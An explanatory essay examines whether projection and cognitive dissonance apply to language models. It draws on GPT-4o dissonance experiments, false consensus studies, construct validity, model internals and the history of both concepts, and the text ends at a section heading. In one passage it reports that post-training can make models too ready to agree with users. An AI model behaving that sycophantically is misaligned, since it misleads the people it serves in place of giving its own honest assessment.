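# Do projection and cognitive dissonance apply to machine learning systems?

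## The question and the background it needs

Psychologists developed the concepts of projection and cognitive dissonance to describe people. People who project see something from their own minds, such as a motive, a fault or an opinion, in others. In 1957, the American psychologist Leon Festinger gave the name cognitive dissonance to the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions. He theorized that this discomfort pushes people to resolve the conflict, often by changing an opinion. Researchers and commentators now use both terms for large language models, the machine learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on how the models behave and partly on what the terms imply.

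### Two cases

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic dissonance experiment for GPT-4o, a model that ran OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024. They told the model that they were collecting essays arguing that Vladimir Putin was a good or a bad leader. They said it was free to choose which kind to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. After the model wrote about 600 words, the researchers announced an unrelated task. They asked it to disregard the essay, draw on its broad knowledge of the world, and rate Putin on 7-point scales, including one from "very bad" to "very good" leader. For comparison, other conversations began with an essay on the normal distribution in statistics.

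Suppose the chatbot rates Putin higher after the favourable essay than after the statistical one. People in similar experiments often move towards the position they have just argued for, and dissonance is the best-known explanation.

The other case concerns what a chatbot expects of people in general. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, borrowed four short stories from a 1977 study of human participants. In one, a professor announces that the course grade will depend on a final paper and lets the class vote on whether to write papers individually or in teams of three, with each team sharing a grade. Participants pick an option and then estimate what percentage of people would agree with them. Choi and colleagues gave the stories to language models they had instructed to play undergraduates. If a model's estimates lean towards whichever option counts as its own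 choice, it shows what psychologists call the false consensus effect, which many of them treat as a kind of projection.

Someone who calls the higher ratings dissonance may mean only that the ratings change as a person's would, that something inside the model plays the role an uncomfortable conflict plays in a person, or that the model was in fact uncomfortable. "Projection" is even more ambiguous, because it also has two psychological senses. It can mean a defence, in which a hostile person denies the hostility and sees it in the neighbours, or something milder, in which people use themselves as a guide to others. The classroom story could show at most the milder kind, because nobody needs to deny a preference for writing papers alone.

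### Constructs and the measurements that stand for them

An experimenter cannot observe dissonance directly and has to infer it from a number on a scale. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. If the tester only wants to forecast sweating, the correlation is enough. Once the tester postulates that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition instead. The two interpretations lead to different predictions, for instance about how the student will react to a threat to their money. To defend the anxiety interpretation, the tester now needs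 several kinds of evidence, including a lack of correlation where the ambition theory predicts one.

An operational definition names the measurement that stands for a construct in a particular study. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, used the time since the last feeding to stand for hunger. The practice goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it. Most philosophers and psychologists later rejected that claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. If hunger were the hours since feeding, it would make no sense to ask whether those hours measure hunger well. But Cronbach and Meehl did ask, and pointed out that elapsed time leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Of two rats that ate at noon, the one that ran all afternoon may need food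 more. Tolman himself never denied that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in a laboratory.

In the Putin experiment, the difference between the average ratings is the operational definition of a change in attitude. The attitude is a construct, and dissonance is another construct that would explain why the attitude changed. In the classroom story, "false consensus effect" refers to little more than the difference between two sets of estimates, so finding that difference is enough to show the effect. Projection is a proposed explanation of the effect and needs separate evidence.

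Cronbach and Meehl's definition is about attributes of people, which adds a difficulty when it is applied to language models. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that changing the respondent changes what a score can mean. A person who agrees with the statement "I worry about the future" lives through time, remains the same person and has a body to which bad things can happen. A language model can give the same answer, but nobody has established these things about it. Lin calls a statistical regularity in a model's output a "measurement phantom" when researchers mistake it for a psychological phenomenon. Lin's companion guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), also warns about the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two constructs as the same because they share a name.

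These warnings leave open whether models have attitudes or dissonance, but the evidence has to come from models, because decades of research linking ratings to attitudes in people will not automatically apply to them. Lin proposes developing computational analogs, which are versions of a construct that keep its theoretical role but allow for a different mechanism.

### Behavioural, functional and experiential readings

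On a *behavioural reading*, a psychological term describes only a pattern of inputs and outputs, though the pattern required can be quite demanding. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask a model 16 different questions about the same case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease. Some questions ask for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and test whether it predicts the rest. If the prediction works, "belief" is a useful word for what the model does, whatever mechanism produces the answers.

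On a *functional reading*, the term refers to an internal process that plays the same causal role as the process in people, whether or not anyone feels it. The idea comes from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that a mental state's role in a larger system makes it the state it is. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, applies this view to pleasant and unpleasant states. A system has a functional version of such a state if something in it has the right causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other internal states.

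Williams also points out that anyone who makes such a claim has to say what the role is, and that it is often unclear which features of the human case are essential. For dissonance, a first attempt might be that a conflict between cognitions produces the state, the state creates pressure to change one of them, and the state subsides when the conflict is gone. Psychologists have also linked dissonance to bodily arousal, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a functional analogue would need a counterpart to arousal.

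On an *experiential reading*, the term refers to a felt state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes what it is like to have an emotion from the causal role the emotion plays. Philosophers often use Ned Block's 1995 distinction here between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) relies on this distinction. If a system had information available in this way, it would still be an open question whether it experiences anything.

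The sentence "The chatbot showed dissonance after writing the essay" is true on the behavioural reading if the chatbot's ratings of Putin rise in the way people's ratings do in such experiments. Those ratings don't establish whether it is true on the functional reading. The clash between the essay and an earlier view may have produced a state inside the model that changed the rating. But the essay is still part of the text the model works from when it answers, so its favourable words may simply make further favourable words more likely, without any conflict. Lehr and colleagues call this possibility a "context window effect". Finding the internal state would still not establish that the sentence is true on the experiential reading, because a state that plays the same role as discomfort may not feel uncomfortable. Lehr and colleagues do not claim that GPT feels discomfort, and they write that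 their results give no reason to think it experiences dissonance in the way people do.

The readings are not completely independent. Williams allows that consciousness may have a functional explanation, in which case evidence about a model's internal organisation would also bear on whether it feels anything. The experiential reading matters more for dissonance, which Festinger defined as an uncomfortable state, than for the milder kind of projection. Using one's own choice to guess what other people would choose need not feel like anything.

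### How a language model produces its answers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Developers usually train it in two stages. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for the models of Anthropic, the AI company that employs the researchers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection of mostly human writing that includes fiction, news, conversations and forum posts. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model will predict better if it has learned something about anger.

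Post-training then tunes the model to reply as an AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to its author. The plain-language companion to their paper, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor. Developers cannot specify what the character should do in every situation, and where they haven't, the model may fall back on what it learned about human behaviour. It is therefore unsurprising that the model sometimes answers as a person would, and this may include standing by what it has just said.

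Post-training can also make a model too ready to agree with its user. Lin traces this to a common method in which developers reward the responses that human raters prefer. This tendency complicates the Putin experiment, because a request for a favourable essay might suggest that the user likes Putin. Lehr and colleagues asked for the model's "true perceptions" partly to reduce this risk.

**Sampling.** A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time. At higher temperatures it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so answers vary. Choi and colleagues used temperature 0 and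 varied the answers by using 40 different student characters. Lehr and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website and repeated each prompt in fresh conversations, 150 times per condition in their larger study. Neither procedure yields a sample of separate individuals. As Lin explains, answers from one model share the same network and training history, so researchers who count them as independent participants will overstate their certainty.

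**The context window.** A model's context window is all the text it can take into account when it produces the next piece of text. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes it from the model's training data and likens it to a working memory. In a chat, the software marks where each user turn and assistant turn begins and passes the whole conversation to the model as one sequence of tokens. Each time the user sends a new message, the input therefore includes the model's earlier replies as text. The conversation does not retrain the model.

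Experimenters can therefore edit a model's conversation history. Lehr and colleagues wanted four ratings of Putin that would not influence one another, so after each answer they replaced the question with the next one. This kept the essay in the conversation but removed the earlier question and rating. Experimenters can also add turns that never took place. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of how models revise their estimates, the researchers write the model's initial estimate themselves, place it in the assistant's turn and then ask for an updated one.

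Choi and colleagues did something comparable with the classroom story. Their analysis needed answers from both sides, so they presented each option to the model as the one it had chosen instead of letting it choose. Participants in the 1977 study made their own choices, but the model's "own" choice was text the researchers had supplied, which makes it harder to say that the model was projecting anything of its own.

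**Activations and probes.** A model turns incoming text into probabilities by computing large sets of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. These matter for the functional reading, which is a claim about what happens inside the model, but not for the behavioural reading. Researchers often study activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from them. To build a probe for fear, they could run frightened and calm passages through the model, record the activations, train the classifier to tell the two apart and then test it on new passages.

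Sofroniew and colleagues used a related method for 171 emotion words. For each one, they had a model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. This gives a pattern for each emotion, and they can measure how strongly it appears when the model processes other text.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the pattern they have found, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes. They still have to work out what the pattern represents. A fear probe may well respond to a story about a frightened sailor because the story is about fear. Similarly, a probe for conflict would have to distinguish a conflict the model is describing from one between its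 essay on Putin and the view it would otherwise have given.

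## How projection was defined, from Freud to social psychology

### Freud's concept and its four conditions

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, first described projection in letters and drafts he sent to his friend Wilhelm Fliess in the 1890s. A draft of January 1895 concerns an unmarried woman who believed that her neighbours were gossiping about her and a former lodger, who had once made a sexual advance to her. Freud supposed that the episode had excited her and that she reproached herself for it. He thought she would not admit the reproach and attributed it to her neighbours instead, which was easier to bear because she could reject an accusation that came from outside.

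In 1911 Freud applied the idea to Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge he had never met, using the memoir Schreber had published of his mental illness. Schreber believed that his former doctor was persecuting him. Freud traced this belief to a thought Schreber could not accept, that he loved the doctor. In Freud's account, the thought first turned into its opposite, "I hate him", and projection then turned that into "he hates me", which let Schreber see his hatred as a response to persecution.

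Psychiatrists have since abandoned the theory that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. The case still shows that Freud thought a feeling could change when it was projected onto another person, whereas most later experimenters looked for the same trait in both people. Freud also wrote in the Schreber essay that projection occurs in ordinary life, for example when people look outside themselves for the cause of a sensation that comes from within. He promised a fuller account of projection but never published one.

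Sigmund Freud's daughter Anna, also a psychoanalyst, listed projection among ten defence mechanisms in *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936). In psychoanalytic theory, a defence mechanism is an unconscious process that protects a person from anxiety, so her list classified projection by its purpose.

These writings contain four conditions for what psychologists now call defensive projection:

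- Possession: the person has the trait, wish or feeling.
- Denial: the person does not acknowledge having it.
- Attribution: the person sees it in someone else.
- Relief: seeing it in someone else spares the person distress.

Attribution is the easiest of these to measure, since people can rate one another. Friends or colleagues can help establish possession of the trait. Denial is harder to establish, because someone who denies being stingy may be telling the truth. To test for relief, an experimenter has to compare people who have projected with people who had no opportunity to, and measure the distress that projection supposedly prevents.

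### Experiments on defensive projection

The American psychologist Robert Sears published one of the earliest tests of projection in 1936. He asked nearly a hundred members of college fraternities to rate themselves and one another on stinginess, obstinacy, disorderliness and bashfulness. Sears measured how much of a trait each man had by the ratings he received from others, and judged whether the man had insight into the trait by comparing those ratings with his self-rating. He measured projection by the ratings the man gave to others.

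Sears found that, across the whole group, men who had more of a trait did not see more of it in others, but among men who lacked insight, they did. For example, stingy men who did not consider themselves stingy tended to rate the other members as stingier. This fits possession, denial and attribution, but Sears did not test for relief. He also observed which men lacked insight rather than causing the lack himself, so some other difference between the men might explain the pattern.

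Later experimenters tried to convince people that they had a threatening trait. In 1962, Dana Bramel showed male students photographs of men and used a rigged dial to convince them that the pictures aroused them sexually, which many of them would have found alarming at the time. Each student then estimated the reading on his partner's dial. Students who had earlier received a flattering report on their personality attributed more arousal to their partners than those who had received an unflattering one. Bramel explained this by dissonance, arguing that the reading conflicted more with a good opinion of oneself than with a poor one. But the students had seen their own dials, so they were not projecting something they were unaware of.

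David Holmes reviewed the research in 1968 and found that this was typical. *Stereotypes Focus Defensive Projection* (Govorun, Fuegen and Payne, 2006) reports that his review found no evidence that people project a trait unless they know they have it. In a second review, in 1978, Holmes also concluded that no one had shown that projecting a known trait reduces stress. The psychologist Gilbert Sherwood disputed these conclusions in 1981, and Holmes defended them. Experiments on whether projection brings relief have continued to give mixed results. Govorun and colleagues list two that found some benefit to the person projecting and two that found none.

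**Projection as a side effect.** In 1997, Leonard Newman, Kimberley Duff and Roy Baumeister proposed an explanation that does not require an unconscious mind to expel a trait. They started from research on thought suppression. In a well-known experiment of 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and found that those people later thought of white bears more often. Newman and colleagues argued that the same thing happens with unwelcome thoughts about oneself:

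1. Something suggests to a person that they may have a bad trait, such as dishonesty.
2. The person tries not to think about it.
3. The effort makes the idea of dishonesty come to mind more easily.
4. When someone else does something ambiguous, such as leaving a shop in a hurry, the person is quicker to see it as dishonest.

To test this, they gave participants false feedback that they had certain undesirable traits, and told them to avoid thinking about one of these traits while they discussed another. The participants then watched a video of a stranger and rated her higher on the trait they had suppressed, but not on the other. The feedback had included both traits, so neither the bad news nor the mere mention of a trait can explain the difference.

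In this model, people still suppress the thought to protect their opinion of themselves, but attributing it to others is a by-product of the suppression. Govorun and colleagues point out that people may feel better if they then compare themselves with someone who now looks worse, but the model does not guarantee that they will.

Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer reached a similar conclusion in 1998, when they reviewed modern evidence on seven Freudian defences. They found good support for some, including denial. They accepted that people sometimes see their own faults in others, but found little evidence that people do this in order to deny the faults. Baumeister co-authored both the model and the review, so their conclusions are not independent.

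**Evidence for relief.** Five years later, Schimel, Greenberg and Martens reported results more favourable to the original theory in *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003). They told participants that a test had shown them to be high or low in repressed anger. Only some participants could then rate an ambiguous person on anger, and those with the high score rated the person as especially angry. All participants also completed word fragments, such as "RA_E", which could become "rage" or "race". This is a common way to measure what is on someone's mind. Among participants who believed they had repressed anger, those who could attribute anger to someone else completed the fewest fragments with angry words. The researchers replicated the basic findings with a different trait.

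A test of relief needs this comparison between participants who could project and those who could not. The result suggests that projecting helped people put anger out of mind. However, word fragments do not measure distress, and the experimenters had just told participants about their supposed anger. The experiment therefore supports a weaker version of the concept, in which people push away a trait that someone has told them they have.

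Govorun and colleagues looked at which faults people see in others. In their first study, 132 students wrote about a time they had succeeded or failed at either an intellectual task or a leadership task. Then, in what they thought was a separate exercise, they listed the traits that people at their university associated with sorority women. Students who had written about an intellectual failure listed traits such as "ditzy" earlier than the other students did, and these traits made up 19% of their lists, compared with 11% to 14% in the other groups. Students who had written about failing as leaders did the same with traits related to poor leadership.

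Semantic priming might explain this without any threat. Someone who has just spent five minutes writing about doing something stupid has stupidity in mind and may mention it sooner for that reason alone. The researchers therefore planned a second study in which the threat concerned either the participant or an acquaintance. Priming should occur in both cases, but a defence should appear only when the threat concerns the participant. They concluded from their four studies that a threat to the self was responsible. Priming might also explain why a language model attributes a trait to someone, since the trait may already be in its context window.

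### Social projection and the false consensus effect

Psychologists also use "projection" when people attribute to others feelings or faults that they don't deny having themselves. In 1924 Floyd Allport used the term "social projection" for the tendency of people in a crowd to assume that everyone else feels as they do. He and Daniel Katz later found that students who admitted to more cheating also thought that more of their classmates cheated.

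The best-known experiments on this milder kind of projection are in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). Choi and colleagues took the stories they gave to language models from this paper. In the first study, 320 Stanford students each read one of the four stories and gave their estimates before stating their own choice. In a later study, the researchers asked other students to imagine that an experimenter wanted them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". In the last study, they actually asked 80 students to do it.

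The table compares the estimates of people who made a choice with those of people who rejected it.

| Choice | Estimate by people who made it | Estimate by people who rejected it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use an interview in a commercial | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Vote for individual term papers | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay a speeding fine by mail | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
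| Wear the sandwich board (imagined) | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

The remaining story, about a referendum on the space programme, produced a smaller gap of 8.9 points. In a separate questionnaire about habits, opinions and personal problems, the difference went in the expected direction for 32 of 34 items, although many were small. For example, people who said they were shy estimated that 45.9% of college students were shy, while people who said they were not shy estimated 35.9%.

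Ross and colleagues defined the false consensus effect by the gap between the two groups' estimates, not by whether either group was wrong. Tightrope walkers can know that few people walk tightropes and still show the effect, as long as they think tightrope walking is a little less rare than other people do. Some later writers, including Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári in *False Consensus Effect*, instead define it as people overestimating how many others share their views.

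The term-paper story shows why the definition matters. Of the 80 students who read it, 80% said they would vote for individual papers, but those students underestimated support for their choice, putting it at 67.4% of their peers. The 20% who preferred group papers thought that 54.1% would agree with them. The story shows a false consensus effect by the relative definition, but only the minority shows it by the other definition.

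The effect itself is well established. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 1985 meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of earlier results, in which Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found an effect of moderate size. It is less clear what produces it. Ross and colleagues suggested several causes:

- People may want to see their own choices as normal and appropriate.
- They tend to spend time with people like themselves, so the behaviour they observe is not a fair sample.
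- Their own choice, and reasons for it, may come to mind more easily than the alternative.
- They may fill in missing details of a situation in a way that affects both their choice and their estimate.

The last of these need not involve projection. Someone who imagines the supermarket interviewer as friendly may decide to sign the release and expect others to sign it, while someone who imagines a pushy interviewer may refuse and expect others to refuse. The imagined interviewer then influences both the choice and the estimate. The estimate might also influence the choice, if people choose what they believe to be popular. Only the first explanation on the list resembles a defence, and even that one lacks denial, because participants stated their choice openly.

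### Dawes's argument that some projection is rational

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist who studied judgment, argued that people who show the false consensus effect may be reasoning correctly from the information they have, despite the word "false" in its name. At least some of their estimates must still be wrong, because people who choose differently give different estimates of the same percentage.

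If nearly everyone would wear the sandwich board, a person picked at random would probably wear it. Learning that a random person would wear it is therefore a reason to think that many would. Dawes (1999) made this point by noting that correlation is symmetric, so a single observation can tell us something about a population. For someone who knows nothing about anyone else, that observation can be their own choice.

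The size of the inference follows from Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Let p be the proportion of students who would wear the board. Suppose a student has no idea what p is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is called a uniform prior, and it gives p an average value of 1/2.

The student now decides to wear the board. According to Bayes's rule, each possible value of p gains or loses weight in proportion to how likely it made that observation. If p is 0.8, the chance that a random student would wear the board is 0.8, and if p is 0.2, the chance is 0.2. The value 0.8 therefore ends up with four times the weight of 0.2. Across all values, the revised weights follow the density 2p, where the 2 makes the total probability equal 1. The student's best estimate of p is the average under those weights:

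∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

A student who refuses has made the opposite observation, which has probability 1 − p. The revised density is 2(1 − p), and the best estimate becomes:

∫₀¹ p × 2(1 − p) dp = 1/3

So one student should estimate that 67% of students would wear the board, and the other that 33% would. They disagree by 33 points only because they have different evidence. Neither has made an error or has anything to protect. If they told each other their choices, both should change their estimates to 50%.

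These numbers are very close to the estimates in the real sandwich-board experiment, which were 62.2% and 33.0%. The match is partly luck, since those figures average two rather different results. The estimates for the "Repent" sign were 63.5% and 23.3%, a larger gap than the calculation allows. The estimates for the "Eat at Joe's" sign were 60.8% and 43.3%, a much smaller gap.

The calculation also depends on the student knowing nothing else. When k people out of a sample of n have made a choice, a uniform prior leads to the estimate

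(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If one person in the sample had chosen differently, the estimate would change by 1/(n + 2), which is a third for a sample of one and 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points, for a sample of 20. A person who already knows what many others chose should therefore give their own choice very little weight.

### The part that remains an error

Dawes showed that a gap can be reasonable, but he didn't show that people arrive at it by reasoning. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether they do by giving people additional information and checking if they used it.

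In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting 1, then 3, then 20 participants who had agreed, and gave a new estimate each time. They also said what they would have done themselves. Another 97 students estimated the percentage of blue chips in an urn after imagining drawing 1, 3 and 20 chips, all blue.

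The first estimates from students who would have worn the sign were about 20 points higher than those from students who would not. After hearing that 20 people had all agreed, the two groups were still about 15 points apart, at 66.7% and 51.8%. By Dawes's formula, a student's own choice should by then have made a difference of only about 4.5 points, and both groups should have been above 90%.

The urn results are even harder to reconcile with Dawes's account of how people reason. After drawing one blue chip, students should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%, but three quarters of them left it at 50%. If they treated their own choice as they treated the chip, most of them would show no false consensus effect. They seem to give too little weight to a single observation of a chip or a stranger, and much more to a single observation of themselves.

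The students only imagined the 20 participants and may have doubted that such a sample was typical, which would give them some reason to keep relying on their own choice. Another of the experiments reduces this problem by comparing the participant with just one other person. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree with it. A computer then showed each student the answer of another participant, apparently picked at random.

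Some students saw an answer that differed from their own. Counting themselves, each knew of one person who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed, so their estimates should on average have been the same. But those who agreed estimated that 58.9% of people would agree, and those who disagreed estimated 47.2%. Across all the students, their own answer made a difference of about 21 points and the other person's a difference of less than 10. The students expected the other person to be influenced by that person's own answer and predicted the size of the effect almost exactly, but they did not correct for it in themselves.

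Krueger and Clement also wanted to separate reasonable projection from excessive projection in a single person's estimates. Their method requires many statements and the true percentage of people who agree with each one. For each statement, they subtract the true percentage from the person's estimate, then correlate these differences with the person's own answers. The correlation is positive if the person overestimates agreement more for statements they agree with than for the others. Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect.

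They illustrate it with four film actors. Actors A and B each appeal to 70% of the public, and C and D to 30%. Suppose someone likes A, B and C but not D, and guesses that 80% of people like each of the first three and 20% like D. The errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points, so the person overestimates the popularity of only the actors they like, and the correlation between liking an actor and the error is 0.66. If the person guesses 60% and 40% instead, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. The person guesses higher for the actors they like in both cases, but relies too much on their own taste only in the first.

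They used this measure to test 122 students on 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I sweat very easily even on cool days", which about 21% of American adults agree with. Students who agreed with that statement estimated that 45% of adults would, and students who disagreed estimated 29%. For all 40 statements, those who agreed gave the higher average estimate. The average truly false consensus effect was a correlation of 0.16, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

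Some of the students had read a warning about the bias, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some did both. None of this reduced the effect. The researchers suspect that people associate themselves with the norm automatically, without any statistical reasoning, but acknowledge that their experiments do not establish the mechanism.

The same data support Dawes in one respect. The students' estimates were slightly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.07 between estimated and true percentages. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. Most people share the majority view on most questions, so the students did better using their own answers as a guide than they would have with no guide. But they relied on their own answers too much, and atypical students did so as much as typical ones.

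### Which conditions the later concepts keep

All the later concepts keep attribution, but they differ on the other three conditions. The suppression model keeps the motive behind denial but does not require the person to be unaware of the trait. Social projection and the false consensus effect apply to welcome and neutral traits as well as faults, so the person may have nothing to deny and no distress to avoid.

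| Concept | Possession | Denial | Attribution | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive projection (Freud) | Required | Required, and unconscious | Required | Required |
| Suppression model (Newman and colleagues) | Fearing that one has the trait is enough | The person tries not to think about it | Required, as a side effect | Possible |
| Social projection | Required, for any characteristic | Not required | Required | Not required |
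| False consensus effect | Required, usually a choice or opinion | Not required | A higher estimate than people who chose the opposite give | Not required |
| Truly false consensus effect | Required, usually agreement with a statement | Not required | Overestimates that follow one's own answers | Not required |

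## How cognitive dissonance was defined and how well its evidence has held up

### Festinger's definition

The basic units of Festinger's theory are cognitions, which his 1957 book defined as "any knowledge, opinion, or belief about the environment, about oneself ..." (quoted in EBSCO's reference article *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*). "Smoking causes cancer" is a cognition, and so is "I smoked a cigarette this morning". An opinion can therefore conflict with an action, because the person's knowledge of having acted is also a cognition.

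Festinger called two cognitions consonant if they are relevant to each other and fit together. He called them dissonant if they are relevant and, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. Most pairs are irrelevant to each other, so they are neither. "I found the task boring" and "I told someone it was fun" are dissonant because people who find a task boring would normally say so. Both can still be true, because Festinger did not mean "follow" in the sense of logical deduction. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) qualifies the expectation behind a similar pair with "at least in our culture".

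Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2020), in *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, summarise the rest of the theory in three claims. People feel discomfort when they perceive a conflict between related cognitions, they are motivated to reduce that discomfort, and they avoid situations and information that could increase it. Festinger compared dissonance to hunger, which makes a person look for food and subsides after a meal. On this account, a person would have no reason to resolve the conflict without the discomfort.

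The theory also says how much dissonance to expect. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues imagine someone who strongly opposes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. Give each of this person's relevant cognitions a weight according to its importance. Let D be the total weight of those that conflict with eating the chops, and C the total weight of those that fit with it. The magnitude of dissonance then depends on the ratio

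D / (D + C)

If the objection to the meat industry has a weight of 6 and the wish for a pleasant family dinner has a weight of 4, the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6. The person can hardly deny having eaten the chops, so they will probably adjust something else. They might add consonant cognitions, for instance that this farm treats its pigs well and that the cook would have been hurt by a refusal. If these have a combined weight of 5, the ratio falls to 6/15, or 0.4. They might instead lower D by softening their view of the meat industry or deciding that one dinner hardly matters.

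These weights are invented, and researchers seldom try to measure real ones. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, complain that the link between the size of a conflict and the strength of the reaction has been little studied, although it is one of the theory's main axioms. Doubling every weight also leaves the ratio unchanged, yet Festinger held that conflicts over important matters produce more dissonance than conflicts over trivial ones. Vaidis and Bran illustrate the difference by comparing having to kill a snail with having to kill a kitten.

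### One word for the conflict and the feeling

Vaidis and Bran, who describe themselves as deeply attached to the theory, have a more basic complaint about its vocabulary. Festinger used "dissonance" for the theory, the conflict between cognitions, and the discomfort that the conflict produces. They suggest calling the conflict "inconsistency" and the discomfort the "cognitive dissonance state".

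The phrase "reducing dissonance" is ambiguous in the same way, because Festinger never said whether he meant resolving the inconsistency or merely feeling better. Someone who eats the pork chops and then watches a film to take their mind off it may feel better without resolving the inconsistency.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, an inconsistency produces discomfort, which the person then tries to reduce. For decades most researchers measured only whether people changed their attitudes, and took a change as proof that they had felt dissonance. Vaidis and Bran call this a logical error. Attitudes can change for other reasons, and people who feel dissonance may deny responsibility, play the matter down or forget about it instead. Likewise, a change in GPT-4o's ratings of Putin is not proof of dissonance.

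### The first experiments

In *Inconsistency in Cognition*, Harmon-Jones, Nail and Boniecki credit the American psychologist Jack Brehm with the first controlled test of the theory, published in 1956, a year before Festinger's book. Brehm asked women to rate household articles such as a toaster, let each choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate everything again. They tended to like the chosen article more than before and the rejected one less, particularly if they had first rated the two about equally. Festinger's theory attributes this to a conflict between the rejected article's good features and the woman's knowledge that she turned it down. The rejected article has more such features when the choice is close.

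Psychologists call this procedure the free-choice paradigm, and they call the widening gap between the ratings the spreading of alternatives. The procedure became a standard way to study dissonance, but a statistical flaw in its design can produce some spreading even when people's preferences have not changed.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction that people who are paid more to say something they do not believe should be less inclined to start believing it. The reward is a consonant cognition because it helps to explain why they said it, so a larger reward increases C and lowers the ratio. Most psychologists of the time would have expected the opposite, since they thought rewards strengthened whatever they followed.

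The experiment used 71 male students at Stanford University. Each spent half an hour putting spools onto a tray and taking them off, and another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely claimed that the study was about how expectations affect performance, and that an assistant had failed to turn up. The assistant's supposed job was to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The experimenter offered some students $1 and others $20 (more than $200 today) to do this instead. Those who accepted told a young woman in the waiting room, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks were interesting. A control group did the tasks but did not praise them to anyone.

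Finally, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), and to say on a similar scale whether they would like to take part in another such study. Each group had 20 students.

| Group | How enjoyable the tasks were | Wish to take part again |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| $20 for the lie | −0.05 | −0.25 |
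| $1 for the lie | +1.35 | +1.20 |

The $1 group's enjoyment ratings differed from those of each other group by more than chance would easily explain. The answers about taking part again followed the same pattern but varied too much to be conclusive. Festinger and Carlsmith also considered whether the students paid $1 had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. Two raters who did not know how much each student had been paid listened to secret recordings of the conversations and judged how persuasive the students were. If anything, the students paid $20 were slightly more persuasive.

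The analysis left out 11 of the 71 students, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the tasks were boring, and another had asked for her phone number so he could explain later. Students who resist the lie may well be the least likely to come to believe it, so excluding them could have raised the $1 group's average. With 20 students per group, a few people could noticeably change that average.

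Even taken at face value, the result supports only part of the theory. Nobody asked the students whether they felt uncomfortable. And as Vaidis and Bran point out, the amount of money varied only how good an excuse the students had, not the inconsistency itself, because all the students who took the money told much the same lie.

### What later versions made essential

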